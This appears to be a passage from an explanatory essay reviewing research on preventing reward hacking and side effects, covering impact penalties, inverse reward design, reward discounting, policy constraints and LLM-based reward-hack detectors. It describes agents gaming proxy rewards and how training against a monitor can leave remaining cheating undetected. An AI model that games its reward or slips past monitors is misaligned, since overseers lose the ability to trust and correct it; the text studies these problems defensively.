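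Suppose a robot on a grid gets 1 point for reaching an exit, and each move of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. It can reach the exit in four moves by pushing a box into a corner, where the box will stay because the robot cannot pull. Walking round the box takes six moves. One other goal, chosen arbitrarily, gives 1 point for getting the box onto a marked square four moves away. Let λ be 0.5.

| First move | Still attainable on the box goal | Change from waiting | Penalty |
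| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 0.656 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the box into the corner | 0 | 0.656 | 0.328 |
| Step round the box | 0.590 | 0.066 | 0.033 |

Without penalties, the push is worth 0.729 and the detour 0.590. With penalties, the push is worth 0.401. The detour is worth 0.467 even if every later step takes the robot further from the box and adds a small penalty. The robot therefore takes the detour and leaves the box alone, although nobody specified that the box mattered.

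*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test. It uses Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Its reward does not depend on the green patterns already there, but a separate score measures how far the agent has disturbed them. Turner and colleagues gave AUP a single other goal, produced by a network that compressed the agent's view into one number. The table compares AUP with an agent that had no penalty.

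| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Task reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

The best result comes from the task the researchers had used to tune the method, and they tested the agents on the same levels they had trained them on. In a further experiment, AUP still caused fewer side effects when every episode used a new level. When the researchers made the penalty much stronger, the agent stopped moving.

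### Choosing a baseline

AUP compares each action with doing nothing. Turner and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty, which counted every cell that differed from the start of the level. This worked well in tasks where nothing changed by itself, and in two of them it prevented more side effects than AUP. But where yellow cells appeared at random, it penalised the agent for changes it had not made, and the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

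A poor baseline can also lead an agent to interfere with other people. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward an agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks. This reward alone could lead a household robot to take away someone's sandwich before they eat it, because eating it would make any future task involving the sandwich impossible. They therefore count only the tasks that would have remained possible under a baseline course of action, such as doing nothing. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when every action has a predictable result.

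Doing nothing isn't always a sensible default either. For a car on a bend, it means leaving the road, so AUP would treat steering as a large side effect. The designers would need a different default, such as slowing down in lane, and they would have to know what is safe in order to choose one.

### The written reward as evidence

Another approach, *inverse reward design*, keeps the written reward, but the agent treats it only as evidence about what the designer wants in the situations the designer considered.

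Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer, Alice, who expects her robot to meet only dirt, grass and its target. She writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. Then the robot meets lava. The method assumes that:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in the training world)

The true reward here is the amount a robot would earn by following the written reward, and β describes how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward. Since the training world contains no lava, a true reward with a penalty for lava explains Alice's choice exactly as well as one without. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the reward she wrote.

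Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step and can take either a six-step route across one square of lava or a ten-step route around it. It treats three possible values for the lava square as equally likely.

| True value of lava | Route through lava | Route round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | −16 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +5 | −1 | −10 |
| Average | −7.7 | −10 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally drives along the middle row into the lava. Averaging over the possibilities doesn't help, because the route through lava still scores better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

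In simulations, the method made the robot cross lava less often, even when the robot had no lava detector and only 50 numbers describing each square. The problem was much harder when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The researchers picked the written rewards themselves or generated them at random, so the tests don't establish how well the method handles real designers' mistakes.

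The worst-case rule also needs a baseline, because shifting every option's measurements by the same amount can change which option has the best worst case. The researchers tried three baselines and found that the average conditions in the training world worked best, but they expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

The rule would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the designer about such cases. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure.

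More seriously, the method protects only against things missing from the situations the designer considered. If Alice had trained the robot on a map with lava and written a reward that sent it straight through the lava, the method would treat that reward as evidence that lava was acceptable. The health-care algorithm's training data already included patients who had gone without care, so similar reasoning would not have cast doubt on the cost label.

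### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers an action's score when estimates of its value disagree:

score = μ ÷ (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

Here μ is the average of five learned estimates of the action's value, σₘ is the disagreement among them, and σₕ is the disagreement among three simulated human raters. In the experiments, λ is 2 and both weights are 0.5, so the divisor is 1 + σₘ + σₕ. An action with μ = 8, σₘ = 2 and σₕ = 1 scores 2, so the agent prefers an action with μ = 5, σₘ = 0.2 and σₕ = 0.1, which scores 3.8.

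The main test used a ten-by-ten grid with three traps that gave high rewards but worked against the true objective. Over the last 100 training episodes, a standard agent visited traps 4,289.5 times on average, compared with 274 times for Singha's agent, a reduction of 93.6 percent. Three established methods for cautious learning did no better than the standard agent.

Another experiment tested the parts of the method separately. The baseline agent made 16.2 trap visits. Measuring both kinds of disagreement without discounting the scores reduced this only to 13.5. Discounting for disagreement among the learned estimates reduced it to 4, and discounting for both kinds reduced it to about zero.

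The last step is weaker evidence than it looks, because Singha programmed one of the simulated raters to be five times as noisy at traps as elsewhere, which guaranteed more rater disagreement there. Real raters might all approve of a trap, and then σₕ would be low and give the agent no warning. The drop from 16.2 to 4 doesn't depend on rater disagreement.

It is also unclear how well the agent did its actual task. Its true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0, but an agent that wandered for all 40 steps without reaching a trap or the goal would also score −4.0. The paper reports an average gap of 3.2 between observed and true returns, but its averages for the two, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

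The formula works only for positive values, because dividing a loss by a larger number makes it look smaller. An uncertain loss of 8 could therefore rank above a certain loss of 5. The method also makes training take two to three times as much computation, and Singha tested it only in simulators.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers can also limit optimisation without estimating which rewards are wrong, for example by keeping the new policy close to one that people already trust. Goldilocks' Law implies that moderate optimisation can do better than none.

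The effect of keeping a new policy close to a trusted one depends on how closeness is measured. Suppose the trusted policy has a 0.1 percent chance at each step of entering a dangerous state that it cannot leave, and the new policy has a 1 percent chance. The KL divergence between their actions at any one step is only 0.014. After 100 steps, however, the trusted policy has entered the dangerous state in 9.5 percent of runs and the new one in 63 percent. A limit on the states visited captures this difference much more directly than a limit on action probabilities.

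*Correlated Proxies* proposes maximising:

proxy reward − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

Under the trusted policy, σ is the standard deviation of the proxy and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The χ² divergence measures how differently the two policies visit states and take actions there, and it penalises very unusual behaviour more heavily than KL does. If r is 0.6, the square root of 1 − r² is 0.8, so any gain in the proxy larger than 0.8 × σ × √χ² guarantees a gain in the true reward. The paper proves that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can give such a guarantee.

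The experiments included the traffic, COVID and insulin tasks that Pan and colleagues studied, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Both limits use χ² divergence.

| Task | Trusted policy | No limit | Limit on actions | Limit on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
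| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both limits prevented the collapse that followed unrestricted training. But the limit on actions did not improve on the trusted policy for COVID or insulin. The limit on states and actions achieved about 86 percent of the possible improvement for insulin, but only 11 percent for COVID. A limit on states alone did better for COVID, at −10.68, but hardly helped in traffic, at −2.18. Designers therefore cannot assume that every limit on states will beat a limit on actions.

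These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers chose using the true reward. Designers in the field can't do that, although the penalties on states also worked over a wider range of strengths. A trusted policy may itself cause harm. If human drivers already take the short cut past the school, software that stays close to their behaviour will take it too.

Liu and colleagues extend the approach with robust optimisation, which aims for good results in the worst case that the designers consider possible.

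For a chatbot that writes a single reply, limiting actions is equivalent to limiting states. With a large reward model standing in for the true reward, the starting model scored 16.37, and unrestricted training lowered the score to 9.16. Training with the usual KL penalty gave a score of 16.81, and training with a χ² penalty gave 16.94. The difference between these last two scores is smaller than the variation between runs with KL.

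### Detectors of reward hacking

Outside checks look for signs of trouble in a system's behaviour without changing its training objective. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models could identify reward hacking in 5,021 cases. The false-alarm rate ranged from 2.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Gemini's overall accuracy was 93.4 percent. If half the cases were hacks, it missed about 11 percent of the hacks.

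When cheating is rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose agents cheat in 100 of 10,000 runs, about the rate for the best models in Gray Swan's tests. A detector with Gemini's error rates would catch 89 of the cheats and raise 218 false alarms, so about seven in ten alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if a person can check each alarm quickly, but not if every alarm shuts down an important service.

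Detection was also worse on long transcripts of agents using tools. For the four strongest models tested on every source, the share of hacks caught was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on these transcripts than on the others. These transcripts also differed from the others in their tasks and in how people had labelled them, so length and tool use may not explain the whole gap.

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested models on 517 synthetic coding transcripts, 249 of them harmless. GPT-5.2 scored 45 percent when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63 percent when it could compare several. These are macro F1 scores, which reflect both misses and false alarms, although the paper calls them detection rates. Tossing a coin would score about 50 percent on an evenly mixed set, so judging transcripts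 one at a time worked badly here.

A detector small enough to train on a laptop can catch most reward hacks when it can read the agents' written reasoning. With the false-alarm rate set at 5 percent, the model in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) missed 17 percent of hacks. On a subset of the transcripts that GPT-5.4 also judged, the small model missed 9 percent and GPT-5.4 missed 29 percent. But when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only actions and results, the small model missed more than 91 percent, and it still missed 77 percent after they retrained it without the reasoning. It therefore depended mainly on how agents described their work, which makes it a poor safeguard if an agent's account is incomplete.

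### Training against a check

An independent measure of outcomes can reveal harm even when nobody knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for. For example, counting patients' chronic conditions revealed harm from a system that predicted medical costs. Once such a measure proves useful, developers may be tempted to train the system on it.

Training on the measure turns it into another proxy. Suppose a model has 100 equally common ways to cheat, and a detector catches 95 of them, or 95 percent of the cheating. If training removes those 95 and leaves the other five, the detector catches none of the cheating that remains. The model may have improved a great deal, but the detector can no longer be used to tell whether it still cheats. Similarly, a hospital that trained its predictor on recorded chronic conditions could no longer use those records as an independent check for patients with undiagnosed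 illnesses.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked as a penalty, and that simulated monitors with random errors did better than real ones of similar accuracy. How developers use the monitor also matters. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested trained models on a fixed set of responses, some of which were hacks. When training had directly minimised the monitor's output, the monitor raised no alarms, although the responses had not changed. When training had used the monitor only to adjust the reward, the monitor still flagged nearly all the hacks, with few false alarms.

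Training on a check can therefore reduce harm without ruining the check, but developers need another measure, kept out of training, to tell whether it has done so. If a company trains fifty versions of a model and releases the one that raises the fewest alarms on this second measure, it is optimising against that measure too, though less strongly than if it had trained on it.

### How much each remedy has to specify

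The main objection to all these remedies is that somebody still has to specify harm. *Correlated Proxies* makes this point about hard constraints, which replace the problem of writing a good reward with the problem of choosing the right constraints and weights. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) likewise describes how hard it is to define a measure of side effects that works in many settings. AUP needs a baseline and a set of other goals, inverse reward design needs a range of possible true rewards, and a detector needs examples that someone has labelled correctly. If all these choices leave out the same harm, adding more remedies won't help.

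A limit can be much cruder than an objective. To put injuries into the delivery router's score, the company would have to estimate the risk on every street and decide how many minutes of delivery time an injury is worth. A rule that closes a street after two collision reports requires neither. If all 10,000 daily trips in the earlier example used one street, the rule would close it after about four days and two injuries, instead of 90 days and 45 injuries. A slightly too strict limit would slow deliveries somewhat, but the router can keep sending vans past the school if its objective is even slightly wrong.

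This reply is convincing when someone records the harm promptly and stopping is safe. The collision rule does nothing about drivers who don't report collisions, and a similar rule would not have detected false debts that the government was counting as savings. Stopping can also cause harm, as it did in 2010 when trading firms withdrew from a falling market to protect themselves.

### Remedies in use

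Developers commonly use the KL penalty when they train deployed chatbots on human feedback. The experiments with side-effect penalties, inverse reward design, uncertainty discounting and limits on the states visited all took place in simulations. The detector benchmarks used recorded or synthetic transcripts, but developers also use monitoring systems in practice, and METR reported mixed results. Closing loopholes sharply reduced cheating in the Reward Hacking Benchmark, which is also a test environment. Among the cruder limits, circuit breakers have the clearest record in live use, because exchanges can compare prices and trading before and after each pause.
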